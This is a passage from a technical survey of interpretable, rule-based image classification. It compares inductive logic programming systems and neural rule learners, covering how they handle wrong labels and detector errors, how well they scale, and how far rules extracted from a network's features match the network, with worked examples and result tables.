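An explanation can also be clear without being useful. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated three types of computer-generated argument for a diagnosis. They found all three at least moderately comprehensible, and those based on feature contributions did best. But in most cases they wouldn't have used such an explanation to justify their decision to a colleague. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) raises the concern that doctors and patients might not fully understand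 rules, even though researchers generally consider them explainable.

Readers' needs also depend on how much they already know. Finzel (2024), in *Human-Centered Explanations*, reports on a three-year project about classifying tissue images and detecting pain from faces. Experts mostly want to check whether a model agrees with their knowledge, while novices want to learn what characterises a class. Psychological studies have found that people recognise information more easily than they recall it, which supports showing specialists a rule to judge instead of asking them to state one. But the rule has to contain something they can recognise, such as a large cup, and an ornithologist would recognise very little in "eyes not black or legs not black".

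Some of the newest systems have not yet been tested with clinicians. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (October 2026) describes if-then rules that compare parts of digestive tract images with learned prototypes. The rules stay the same length as the system adds prototypes, so accuracy can improve without the rules growing as RAPID's warbler rule did. How well clinicians understand these rules is a question for future work.

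*Fool Me Once?* (2024) uses a better design than asking people for their opinions. It gave 85 clinical participants an AI system's findings on medical images, with explanations in words, pictures or both, and measured whether the explanations helped them tell correct findings from wrong ones. The researchers set the system's accuracy at 70%, so someone who accepted every finding would be right 70% of the time. A useful explanation has to raise that figure. The same test would work for RAPID or HEPHA. Researchers could show ophthalmologists an eye, its label and the clause that applied, and count how many of the wrong labels they catch. Researchers could then ask them to edit the rule and measure its accuracy on new images.

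### Predicate names and what detectors respond to

The students in the family experiment did better with familiar names because they already knew what a father is. A specialist likewise assumes that `has_eye_color(X, black)` describes the eyes, although the predictor may have responded to something else in the image.

This can make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose an ornithologist deletes the clause "eyes not black" because orange-crowned warblers have dark eyes. The ornithologist is right about the bird. But if the predictor often fails to report black eyes for this species and rarely fails for the other two, the clause helped to tell the species apart, and deleting it removes correct labels and lowers accuracy. It would be better to correct the predictor, or at least to rename the predicate to "the predictor reports black eyes", so that nobody mistakes it for a statement about the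 bird.

*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses one cause of the mismatch, "concept leakage", in which graded scores can carry unintended information. To avoid this, its system learns rules from yes-or-no concepts. On two tasks the system was about as accurate as other interpretable methods, and it did better on images that differed from the training data. But RAPID's facts are already yes-or-no, and its warbler rule is still a poor guide to the bird.

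HEPHA's main safeguard is its display of the detected boxes and outlines. One participant looked at the detected objects whenever they weren't sure how to edit a rule. Checking the display works well for a cabinet and even better for glaucoma, because an eye specialist can see immediately whether the cup's outline is in the right place.

Highlighting doesn't work for the bird attributes, because their predictors judge the whole photograph and draw no box. Negated literals are also difficult because, as Finzel points out, highlighting can't express absence. When a clause requires "no cabinet", the specialist has to notice a cabinet that has no box around it. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) argue in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, the paper on CoReX, that highlighted pixels may be too unspecific when a class depends on relations between parts of an image. A short sentence beside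 the picture, such as "no cabinet found" or "the tumour touches the fat", would help with both absence and relations.

An interface could also let specialists check a predicate before they edit any rule that contains it. HEPHA's gallery already filters images by label, and it could also filter them by predicate, showing ten random photographs with reported gray wings and ten without. If 30% of the "gray wings" reports were wrong, the ten photographs with that report would include at least one mistake 97% of the time. The check would take about a minute, and specialists wouldn't need to know any logic to do it.

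A sample like this reveals wrong answers but not right answers based on the wrong evidence. A predictor that uses the head to predict wing colour, as in Saralajew and colleagues' audit, would still be correct for most photographs of a familiar species. To detect this, the specialist needs pictures in which the wings are out of view or digitally covered with a plain patch. If the predictor still reports gray wings, it is using some other part of the picture, and an ornithologist shouldn't rely on the predicate's name when editing the rule.

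## Label errors, detector errors and large tasks

RAPID's learner treats every label and every fact as correct, and its rules have to fit all the labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong label can therefore produce a rule that makes no sense to users.

### One wrong label

Suppose the specialist labels the ten rooms again but accidentally clicks "conference room" for b3, a picture in which the detector found no table, person, microphone or cabinet. FOIL still learns "a table and no cabinet" first, which covers c1 to c4. That leaves c5 and b3. "Microphone" covers c5, "no person" covers b3, and neither covers a negative example, so both become clauses:

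```
conference_room(X) ←
    (has_object(X, table) ∧ ¬has_object(X, cabinet))
    ∨ has_object(X, microphone)
    ∨ ¬has_object(X, person)
```

The last clause turns every empty kitchen and bedroom into a conference room.

Now suppose the specialist labels b3 correctly but calls c2 "other". The pictures c3 and c4 have the same facts as c2, so no clause can cover them without also covering c2. RAPID's published algorithm stops only when it has covered every positive example, so it would never finish. With a larger vocabulary, the learner would usually find an accidental difference between the pictures, such as whether they contain a lamp, and add it to the rule.

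Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of human labellers on ImageNet at about 95%. At that rate, a set of 12 labels contains at least one mistake 46% of the time, and a set of 39 labels 86% of the time. A specialist choosing between two or three classes may well do better. RAPID's experiments don't measure the effect of a few mistakes, because the script that stood in for the specialist always gave the correct label.

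### Detector errors in a clause

Wrong facts are probably more common than wrong labels because there are more facts. The ten rooms have ten labels but 40 facts, counting absences. If each label and each fact has a 95% chance of being correct, independently, there is a 60% chance that all the labels are correct but only a 13% chance that all the facts are. Many wrong facts do no harm, but if the detector misses the table in c2, that picture has the same facts as b1 and b2, and the effect on the learner is the same as if somebody had mislabelled the picture.

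Hillerström and Burghouts (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, looked for vehicles on bridges in satellite images. They found 17 especially hard images among the 297 negative ones. Detector errors were the cause in 15 of these and label errors in two.

Detector errors can also make a correct rule fail on new images. Suppose a clause requires a tumour, a region of fat and contact between them, and the extractor finds each 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the clause covers 0.9³, or about 73%, of the scans it should. But the errors may well occur together, and if they all fall in the same blurred 10% of scans, the clause covers 90%.

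Joining clauses with "or" makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. If two clauses apply to an image and each independently has a 73% chance of covering it, at least one covers it 93% of the time. If each clause independently covers 3% of the images from other classes by mistake, a rule with three clauses covers 9% of them, and a rule with 15 clauses, like the one for the orange-crowned warbler, covers 37%.

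Negation reverses the effect of each error:

| Detector error | Clause that requires a cabinet | Clause that requires no cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| misses a real cabinet | may miss an image it should cover | may cover an image it should exclude |
| reports a cabinet that isn't there | may cover an image it should exclude | may miss an image it should cover |

If the detector finds 90% of tables and 80% of cabinets, the clause "a table and no cabinet" covers 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the kitchens that have both. A specialist who sees these kitchens among the conference rooms might edit the clause even though it is correct.

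### Allowing some mistakes

Most ILP approaches can learn from noisy data, as *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) points out, citing Quinlan's 1990 paper among others. Zhang and colleagues' description of the rules that ILP learns as very sensitive to noise is therefore too general. RAPID is that sensitive because it requires exact coverage, a condition that Wang and colleagues plan to relax.

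The simplest remedy is to let a clause cover a few negative examples. Aleph has a setting for the maximum number, which is zero by default, and another for the minimum number of positive examples a clause must cover. Requiring two positive examples would remove the "no person" clause, which covers only b3, but it would also remove the "microphone" clause, because c5 is the only conference room that still needs it. With ten labels, a learner can't tell a mistake from a rare kind of conference room, but a specialist can by looking at the picture.

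Hillerström and Burghouts set the allowance for mistakes as a percentage, and used 15% in their experiments. That permits one mistake in eight negative examples, but none in the three images that RAPID starts from.

Another approach is to weigh mistakes against the length of the rule, following the principle of *minimum description length*. MaxSynth, a version of Popper, chooses the rule with the lowest cost:

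cost = literals in the rule + positive examples missed + negative examples covered

*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) explains that ILP systems often overfit by adding clauses for individual noisy examples. Such a clause has at least two literals, counting its conclusion, and corrects only one error, so adding it always increases the sum of literals and errors.

ILASP lets the user give each example its own penalty. The table shows both methods applied to the ten rooms, with b3 mislabelled. In the last column, the specialist has marked b3 as doubtful, so the penalty is 1 for a mistake on b3 and 5 for a mistake on any other picture.

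| Rule | Literals | Labels it contradicts | Cost, equal penalties | Cost, b3 doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table and no cabinet, or microphone, or no person | 7 | none | 7 | 7 |
| table and no cabinet, or microphone | 5 | b3 | 6 | 6 |
| table and no cabinet | 3 | c5, b3 | 5 | 9 |
| no cabinet | 2 | b1, b2 | 4 | 12 |

With equal penalties, the rule with the lowest total penalty is "no cabinet", which would accept most bedrooms. It drops the absurd clause but also nearly everything useful. If the specialist had labelled ten copies of each picture and made the same single mistake, the total penalty would be 6 for the two-clause rule and 31 for "no cabinet". The best rule therefore depends on the number of labels, a dependence that Hillerström and Burghouts also criticise. MaxSynth works well for large collections but is risky for a dozen images.

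With the separate penalties, the learner finds the right rule from only ten labels if the specialist knows which label is doubtful. The penalties don't help when the specialist clicks the wrong label by accident. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) tested ILASP on a graph problem with 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels wrong. It notes that, with few examples, the learner is more likely to fit the wrong labels or fail to fit some correct ones.

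People can record their doubts without much effort. The crowd workers who described the bird photographs marked each attribute as "definitely", "probably", "guessing" or "not visible". However, the usual way of cleaning that dataset discards these marks (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023, *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*).

All these methods produce ordinary rules, often shorter ones, so readability suffers little. But a rule no longer has to agree with the labels it was learned from, so a program should show the specialist every labelled image that contradicts the rule. For the ten rooms, that list would contain only b3, and the specialist could resolve the contradiction by looking at the picture.

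### Keeping the detector's scores

Tolerating a few contradictions also helps when facts are wrong, but it doesn't recover what a cut-off discards, such as a table that scores just below the cut-off. Hillerström and Burghouts built Propper, which proposes rules as Popper does but tests them directly on the scores. It multiplies scores for "and", adds them for "or" up to a maximum of 1, and subtracts a score from 1 for "not".

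One test of Propper used 1,728 everyday photographs, and the task was to recognise a person next to a car. Grounding DINO supplied the objects and their scores, and each system learned from eight positive and eight negative examples. Over five runs, Propper had an average F1 of 0.947. Popper, which needs a score cut-off, had an F1 between 0.320 and 0.596 with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.5, and the better of two support vector machines reached 0.668. On the hardest set of satellite images, the basic version of Popper scored zero and Propper did best.

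This is encouraging for learning relations from few images, which RAPID's experiments hardly tested. But it covers only two relations, and the researchers chose both as suitable tasks for ILP.

In two of the five runs, Popper also found Propper's best rule, which requires a person on a car. The rule had an F1 of 1.0 with Propper and 0.72 with Popper. The difference came entirely from facts the cut-off had removed.

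Propper's rules look like any others, but it is harder to explain why one applied. Suppose a rule has 15 clauses and an image satisfies each with a probability of only 0.04. These probabilities add up to 0.60, so the image could be put in the class even though each individual clause almost certainly doesn't apply. If the clauses were independent, the correct probability that at least one applies would be 0.46. A specialist who asked which clause was responsible would get no useful answer.

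### Rules inside a neural network

*Differentiable* rule learners adjust weights gradually, as in neural network training, instead of searching for rules. A wrong label then shifts the weights slightly rather than forcing the learner to add a clause. However, it is difficult to extract readable rules from the trained network.

Baugh and colleagues use a network in *disjunctive normal form*, the "or" of "ands" that RAPID's rules also have. One layer of units represents the clauses and the next joins them. Each unit computes

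output = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

Each input xᵢ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and wᵢ is its weight. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Setting δ to 1 makes the unit behave like "and", and setting it to −1 makes it behave like "or". For "a table and no cabinet", the weights could be 6 for the table and −6 for the cabinet, so that β = 6 − 12 = −6:

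| Table | Cabinet | Sum before tanh | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 | true |
| yes | yes | 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 | false |
| no | no | −6 + 6 − 6 = −6 | false |
| no | yes | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 | false |

Training starts with δ close to zero and increases its magnitude slowly, so the units gradually become logical. After training, a program removes the weights that have little effect, retrains the rest and sets each remaining weight to 6, −6 or 0, so that it can read the clauses from them.

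This last step can lose accuracy. On bird attributes, the network was perfect with up to 200 species, but with 25 or more, the extracted rules did worse than the network. A specialist would then be reading rules that don't fully match the classifier. The bird results also don't show how noise affects the method, because Baugh and colleagues used the species-wide attributes, which a simple lookup table could also have classified perfectly.

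Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) tested their learner, ANDRE, with wrong labels. For each predicate in each clause, ANDRE learns the probabilities that the clause requires, forbids or omits the predicate. It evaluates a clause by taking roughly the lowest value among its literals instead of multiplying the values. Ten literals with a value of 0.9 give about 0.9, whereas their product is 0.35. This makes training easier, but the result is no longer the probability that the clause is true.

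The tests used random numbers in place of detector scores, and a hidden rule determined the labels before the researchers flipped some of them:

| Hidden rule | Examples | Share of wrong labels at which ANDRE found the rule | Share at which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one clause | 200 | 10%, 20%, 25% | 30% |
| two clauses | 500 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 35%, 45% |
| three clauses | 1,000 | 5%, 10%, 15% | 20%, 25% |

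ANDRE found the rule in 9 of the 14 tests, while DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner, found it in only one. This tolerance is impressive but requires hundreds of examples. Even with perfect labels, ANDRE needed 50 examples to find a single clause with two literals; 20 were not enough. For a specialist with 12 to 39 labels, a search-based learner and a careful check of the labels still seem the better choice.

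### Which errors show in the rules

A wrong label often shows up in the learned rule, as with the clause "no person". Reading the rules can also expose bad ones that have high accuracy. From a collection of facts about countries, ANDRE learned rules for when one place lies in another. Under one sensible rule, X is in Y if X is in some Z that is in Y. Under a second rule, X is in Y if some Z is in X and borders Y, which puts Europe in Germany because France is in Europe and borders Germany. The two rules had training accuracies of 99.26% and 99.25%, presumably because most pairs of places are negative examples and any rule that rarely applies gets those right.

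Similarly, one of Propper's runs produced a rule that, as printed, requires a single object to be both a person and a car. Anybody who read the rule would reject it, yet its F1 was 0.88.

Omissions are harder to notice. If MaxSynth drops the clause for microphones, the remaining rule looks reasonable, and to notice the gap the specialist would have to remember that some conference rooms have no table.

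Errors in the extractor may not be visible in the rule, as the identical rules from Popper and Propper show. Consistent errors are the hardest to find. If a segmenter made the cup's area 10% too large in every eye, the learner would choose a cup-to-disc threshold of about 0.34 instead of 0.31. The rule would look just as plausible and classify the eyes just as well until the hospital replaced the segmenter. Somebody has to compare the outlines with the photographs to find such an error. When an image has the wrong label, a specialist should therefore check its facts before editing the rule.

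### More predicates, longer clauses, more classes

The time that a learner needs depends on how many clauses it might have to consider. With RAPID's 112 bird attributes, each of which a clause can require or forbid, the number rises steeply with the length of the clause:

| Literals in the clause | Possible clauses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 99 million |
| 5 | 4.3 billion |

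Doubling the number of attributes, or the number of constants that each can take, makes the number of three-literal clauses about eight times larger.

Relations add to this, because the learner also has to check combinations of objects. Some of the satellite images contain more than 100 objects, so a clause with three variables has more than a million possible combinations in a single image. A good program can skip most of them, for instance by trying only bridges for a variable that the clause requires to be a bridge.

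FOIL avoids most of this work by choosing one literal at a time, but exact learners can't. In Baugh and colleagues' tests, FastLAS learned perfect rules for up to 100 bird species, and they were shorter than the neural network's. It ran out of memory with all 200 species, and also on every version of a text task in which one report could have several labels, even with only three possible labels.

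The neural rule learner could at least process these reports, but it did so badly. Its F1, averaged over the labels, fell from 0.745 with three possible labels to 0.094 with 22, while an ordinary small network scored 0.545 with 22. The rule learner had reached about 0.45 earlier in training, but lost most of that as its units became strictly logical, which was needed to make its rules readable.

Other systems handle more data. Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*, found rules for 150 kinds of object in Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, with a million objects in total. They report that most earlier differentiable learners were limited to fewer than ten relations and a thousand objects. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) instead reduces the search before learning begins. For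 birds, a program could discard every clause that requires legs to be both black and yellow.

HEPHA has only worked on small tasks so far, with 45-second rounds involving two to four classes and 300 to 400 images. If the time grew in proportion to the number of classes, a round with 200 classes would take nearly 40 minutes. It could easily take longer, since every new class also adds labelled images for each rule to exclude. Zhou and colleagues expect difficulties with many classes and suggest learners that use a more expressive logic. Such learners might help with complicated medical images, but they usually require a larger search.

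A large task may exceed the specialist's available time before it exceeds the computer's memory. RAPID's bird rules averaged 9.7 clauses per species, so 200 species would need about 1,900 clauses. An ornithologist who spent one minute on each would take 32 hours to read them once. Dividing the task would make more sense, with one set of rules for telling warblers from gulls and another for telling the warblers apart, so that the ornithologist could work on a few species at a time.

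## Learning rules over a neural network's own features

All the learners described so far start from named predicates, such as "cabinet" or "touches". But sometimes nobody has trained a detector for the features that matter, or nobody knows which features those are. In other cases, a hospital already uses a neural network and wants to find out how it tells images apart. For both problems, researchers have tried learning rules over features a network developed during training. These features have numbers instead of names at first, so somebody has to work out what they represent before a specialist can judge the rules.

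### Filters as predicates

Much of this work uses *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs). Each layer of a CNN contains *filters*, small grids of weights that respond wherever a certain pattern appears in the image. In early layers the patterns are edges and colours, while a filter in the last convolutional layer may respond to whole objects, such as beds. Normally, a few final layers turn these responses into a class. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace those final layers with rules, in four steps:

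1. They run every training image through the trained network and record how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to it.
2. They turn each response into "true" or "false" by comparing it with a threshold for that filter, which is 0.6 times its mean response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation.
3. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M finds rules in the resulting table, which has one row per image and one column per filter.
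4. A program names the filters that appear in the rules, using pictures in which people have outlined and named every object.

If a filter has a mean response of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, its threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8, so a response of 9 counts as "true" although it is below average. A filter whose responses vary little can therefore be "true" of most images.

FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". It adds literals to a clause much as FOIL does. If the clause still covers some negative examples, the program swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions in the same way. The user sets a clause's maximum ratio of false positives to true positives and the minimum number of examples it must cover, so a single wrong label doesn't necessarily produce its own clause. The rules form an ordered list, and the first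 rule that applies determines the class.

One such rule might classify a picture as a bathroom if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and no exception applies. To name filter 54, the program takes the ten annotated pictures that activate the filter most strongly and scores each kind of object by how much of the highlighted area it occupies. If bathtubs score clearly higher than everything else, the program names the filter `bathtub`. If several objects have similar scores, it includes them all in the name. For example, with an allowed margin of 0.1, scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers give the name `cabinets1_door1`.

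The table shows results for photographs of rooms and for German traffic signs. *Fidelity* is the share of images that the rules and the original network assign to the same class. Where there are two figures, the second is for a network trained with Elite BackProp, a method that concentrates each class on a few filters.

| Classes | CNN's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Literals in the rules |
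|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% / 92% | 93% / 93% | 28 / 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 84% / 86% | 85% / 87% | 49 / 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 64% / 67% | 67% / 70% | 131 / 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 42% / 44% | 46% / 49% | 131 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% / 85% | 75% / 85% | 418 / 99 |

The rules work well for telling bathrooms from bedrooms, but with ten kinds of room they disagree with the network on more than half of the pictures, so they are a poor guide to how it works. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the second step, which discards the strength of each response. Their rules still improve on those of *ERIC* (2020), an earlier system that also turns filters into predicates and lost about 10% in accuracy on average even in the best case. On the tasks used to compare the two systems, ERIC's rules averaged 211 literals, against 120 for NeSyFOLD and 36 for NeSyFOLD with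 Elite BackProp. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes a variant that first groups filters responding to similar parts of the images, so that several filters for beds can become one predicate.

### Training a transformer to suit the rules

*Vision transformers* don't have filters of this kind. They divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer, which makes it harder to find a part of the network that responds to only one object. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replace the final layer with 128 new units and train the network with three additional aims. Each unit's output should be close to 0 or 1, only a few units should be active for any image, and images of the same class should activate the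 same units. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over these units.

| Classes | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with rules | Different units in the rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 12 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 44 | 51 |

The rules are far shorter than NeSyFOLD's, and on most tasks they are more accurate than the ordinary transformer. However, they use about one unit per class, which suggests that many of the units have become class detectors. The training encourages this because it uses the class labels to make images of the same class activate the same units. If a unit detects bedrooms, the rule "a bedroom if this unit is active" repeats the network's decision without explaining it. The gain in accuracy may come from the new training objectives rather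 than the rules. Researchers could test this by training a transformer with the same objectives and an ordinary final layer that chooses the class.

The rules for three rooms, which are 99% accurate, show how hard such a short list can be to interpret:

```
1. bedroom(X)  ← bed(X)
2. bathroom(X) ← ¬water_cooler_tray_refrigerator_range(X)
3. kitchen(X)  ← refrigerator(X)
```

The second rule makes sense only because the first has already picked out the bedrooms. It still doesn't test for anything that belongs in a bathroom, so a photograph of a street would also count as a bathroom if it activated neither of the first two units.

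### When a filter has the wrong name

Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of these names are misleading. They looked at the images that activated each unit most and found that the `bed` unit consistently responded to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this is common because a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons. It therefore spreads each feature over several neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

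Names for a network's features are more reliable when the images contain few things to confuse. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a network that reads noughts-and-crosses boards in which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. After training, one can see which of the three symbols each of its three output units responds to. But a photograph of a kitchen contains dozens of objects, many of which usually appear together, so a filter that seems to respond to refrigerators may instead respond to the cupboards around them.

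Padalkar and colleagues checked NeSyFOLD's filter names on test images that the rules had classified correctly. They looked at the part of each image that activated the filter and accepted the name if at least one of the objects in the name was visible there. Longer names passed more often, as expected, since `cabinets1_door1` is correct if either a cabinet or a door is visible. The check left out misclassified images, which are the ones a specialist would most want to understand.

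As with the bird attributes, a misleading name can make a seemingly sensible edit harmful. If the filter called `bathtub` also responds to kitchen sinks, the clause "a picture with a bathtub shows a bathroom" will misclassify many kitchens as bathrooms. A random sample of pictures in which the filter is active would probably reveal this, but the ten pictures with the strongest responses might not, because they are the most likely to contain bathtubs. Concept bottleneck models reduce the naming problem by training the network on concepts that people have labelled.

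### CoReX and the teapot rule

NeSyFOLD's rules can require a spout and a handle, but not a spout to the right of a handle. CoReX, which Finzel and colleagues designed to explain trained CNNs, adds such relations. It begins with *relevance propagation*, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers to find out how much each part contributed. If neuron *i* has activation aᵢ and passes it on to neuron *j* with weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance is

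Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose the output for "teapot" has a relevance of 8 and three neurons feed into it. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight gives 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. The neurons therefore receive 3/4, 2/4 and −1/4 of the relevance, or 6, 4 and −2. The third value is negative because that neuron counted against "teapot". The total is still 8, and the calculation continues in the same way down to the pixels.

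CoReX repeats this for one filter at a time, with the other filters in the layer switched off, to show where in the image that filter contributed to the decision. It treats each filter as one "concept", an assumption that often fails for the reason Sawant and Krejčí give. It keeps the most relevant filters, draws a polygon around the region each one highlights and computes how the polygons relate in space: left or right, above or below, near or far, touching or overlapping. A person can then name a filter by looking at the images in which it contributed most.

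Finally, Aleph learns rules from these facts. The positive examples are the images that the network calls teapots, whether or not they show one, because the rules are meant to be a *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates another model's outputs. For teapots and vases, one rule is:

```
is_class(A) ← right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle))
```

The rule classifies an image as a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both counted in favour of "teapot" (`pos`). It covers only teapots that face right, so Aleph needs other clauses for the rest. The direction a teapot faces depends on the photographer, so a person would be unlikely to define a teapot this way, but the rule may still describe one group of images that the network recognises.

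### Does the network use the same features?

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the right or wrong places, on photographs of women and men, on teapots and vases, and on healthy and cancerous colon tissue. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100%, much higher than NeSyFOLD's, but the two figures measure different things. NeSyFOLD's rules had to match the network on new images. Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules from the training images and the test images, and appear to have measured fidelity on the same images from which Aleph had learned. A list of memorised images would also score 100% on such a test, and Aleph does store a positive example as a special case when it can't find a clause for it.

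On the training faces, the network wrongly accepted seven scrambled faces, and the rules disagreed with the network on seven of the 500 images. If these are the same seven, the disagreements matter, because the rules match the network on every image except the ones it got wrong.

Finzel and colleagues also ran a more demanding test by switching off filters in the network itself. They first switched off only the filters with low relevance, and then also the ones that appear in the rules. If the network depends on the features in the rules, its F1 score should fall at the second step.

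| Images | Filters in the rules | F1 without the low-relevance filters | F1 without the rules' filters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| faces, training images | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| faces, test images | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| women and men, test images | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| colon tissue, test images | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| teapots and vases, training images | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the faces, the score drops sharply to 0.669, about what a network would get by accepting every face as correct if half of them are. This is good evidence that the network needs those filters, although it would be stronger if switching off an equal number of other relevant filters had lowered the score less.

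The network classified teapots just as well without any of the filters that the rules mention, even though the rules agreed with it on 99.7% of the images. It must be able to recognise teapots from other filters, perhaps because several filters respond to spouts. The same happened with the colon tissue, the only medical task. High fidelity therefore shows that the rules give the same answers as the network, not that the network depends on the features they mention, though a pathologist reading the rules could easily conclude that it does.

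#### What the bird experts preferred

In a separate study, four people experienced in identifying birds ranked explanations of how a network tells groups of sparrows or blackbirds apart. They compared highlighted images, sentences generated from the rules, the two combined, and official descriptions of the species. They ranked combined explanations and official descriptions above images or sentences alone.

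The experts' agreement was 0.70 for the sparrows but only 0.18 for the blackbirds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rankings would produce. They ranked the official descriptions highly, although these contain no information about the network. They were judging how useful an explanation is for telling the birds apart, and an explanation can be very useful for that without being true of the network.

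### Rules without labels for the parts

NeSyFOLD and CoReX both start from a trained classifier. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) instead presents γILP, a system that cuts images into parts, groups similar parts and learns rules over the groups. γILP is meant to avoid what the paper calls *label leakage*, in which the rule learner receives labels for the parts of an image, such as "red triangle", from a person or a trained detector. Labels for whole images are still allowed. In machine learning, the phrase usually means that the correct answer has slipped into the input by mistake. By the paper's definition, RAPID and HEPHA have label leakage throughout, since all their facts come from trained detectors. This is fine when a good detector exists, but it limits them to features that somebody has already labelled.

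γILP works as follows:

1. It cuts each object out of the picture, and a pretrained network turns the cut-out into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program groups similar objects. It trains together with the rule learner, so the groups can shift to suit the rules.
3. The learner finds rules with placeholder predicates, such as "the picture is positive if p₁(V, R)", where V and R each stand for a cluster.
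4. A language model looks at sample objects from V and R, describes how they are related, and so gives p₁ a name.

The tests used *Kandinsky patterns*, artificial pictures of red, blue and yellow circles, squares and triangles on a grey background. In the "two pairs" pattern, one pair of objects has the same shape and colour, and another pair has the same shape but different colours. The other two patterns require at least one red object or at least one triangle. Each system learned from 30 pictures and classified another 30:

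| Pattern | γILP | Vision transformer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two pairs | 75% | 63% | 46% | 67% |
| one red | 100% | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| one triangle | 100% | 90% | 100% | 78% |

Each figure is the best of ten runs, which raises every system's score. Tossing a coin for each of the 30 pictures would give a best-of-ten score of about 64%. The transformer's 63% on "two pairs" is therefore no evidence that it learned anything, and neither is γILP's 64% on the same task with a weaker pretrained network. The two language models are now several generations old.

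γILP's rules are correct for the two easy patterns. For "one red", one cluster contained red squares and another contained red circles and triangles, and the language model's descriptions led to the rule "contains something red". For "two pairs", the clusters contained triangles of different colours in one rule and circles of different colours in another, which led to the rule "two objects with the same shape and different colours". This is only half of the pattern, so a picture with a red triangle, a blue triangle, a yellow circle and a red square satisfies the rule although it contains only one pair. Anyone who knew the pattern would notice that half of it was missing from the rule, which is an advantage over a transformer that is wrong about as often.

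These pictures are much simpler than medical images. The objects stand alone on a plain background and come in only nine combinations of shape and colour, so they are easy to cut out and group. Tumour tissue has no such clean edges, and clusters of tissue patches might reflect the staining or the microscope more than the disease.

An earlier system, NeurRL, avoids cutting out objects. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, split a sequence of measurements into short pieces, cluster the pieces and learn rules about which pattern occurs in which region. They can treat an image the same way by joining its rows of pixels into one long sequence. This puts vertically adjacent pixels far apart, so the method seems less suitable for features that depend on shape.

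### Inventing predicates from named ones

*Predicate invention*, the general term for learning new predicates along with the rules, does not have to start from nameless clusters. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, give their system basic predicates for the shape, colour, direction and distance of objects, and let it combine them. It rates each candidate by two scores:

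- *necessity*, the average probability that the candidate is true of a positive picture;
- *sufficiency*, 1 minus the average probability that it is true of a negative picture.

Suppose every positive picture contains two objects of the same colour, blue in half the pictures and red in the other half, and no negative picture contains a blue or red pair. "A blue pair" and "a red pair" then each have a necessity of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 1. The system joins them with "or" to form a new predicate with a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. It can use this predicate in further definitions, such as one for two objects that share both a colour and a shape.

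The system found the correct rule for most of the Kandinsky patterns that Sha and colleagues tried. For "full house", which has 3,024 positive variants, it found no complete description but reached 90% accuracy. Its invented predicates are easier to check than γILP's clusters, because a specialist can read the definition of "same colour" instead of guessing from sample pictures what a cluster has in common. However, somebody has to supply detectors for the basic predicates.

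A vision-language model can reduce that work. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* uses the same model to generate the predicates and to evaluate them on new images, so no separate detector is needed.

### Whether a correction reaches the classifier

In RAPID and HEPHA, the rules assign the labels, so a specialist who edits a rule changes the classifier. With rules over a network's features, the effect of an edit depends on what the rules are for:

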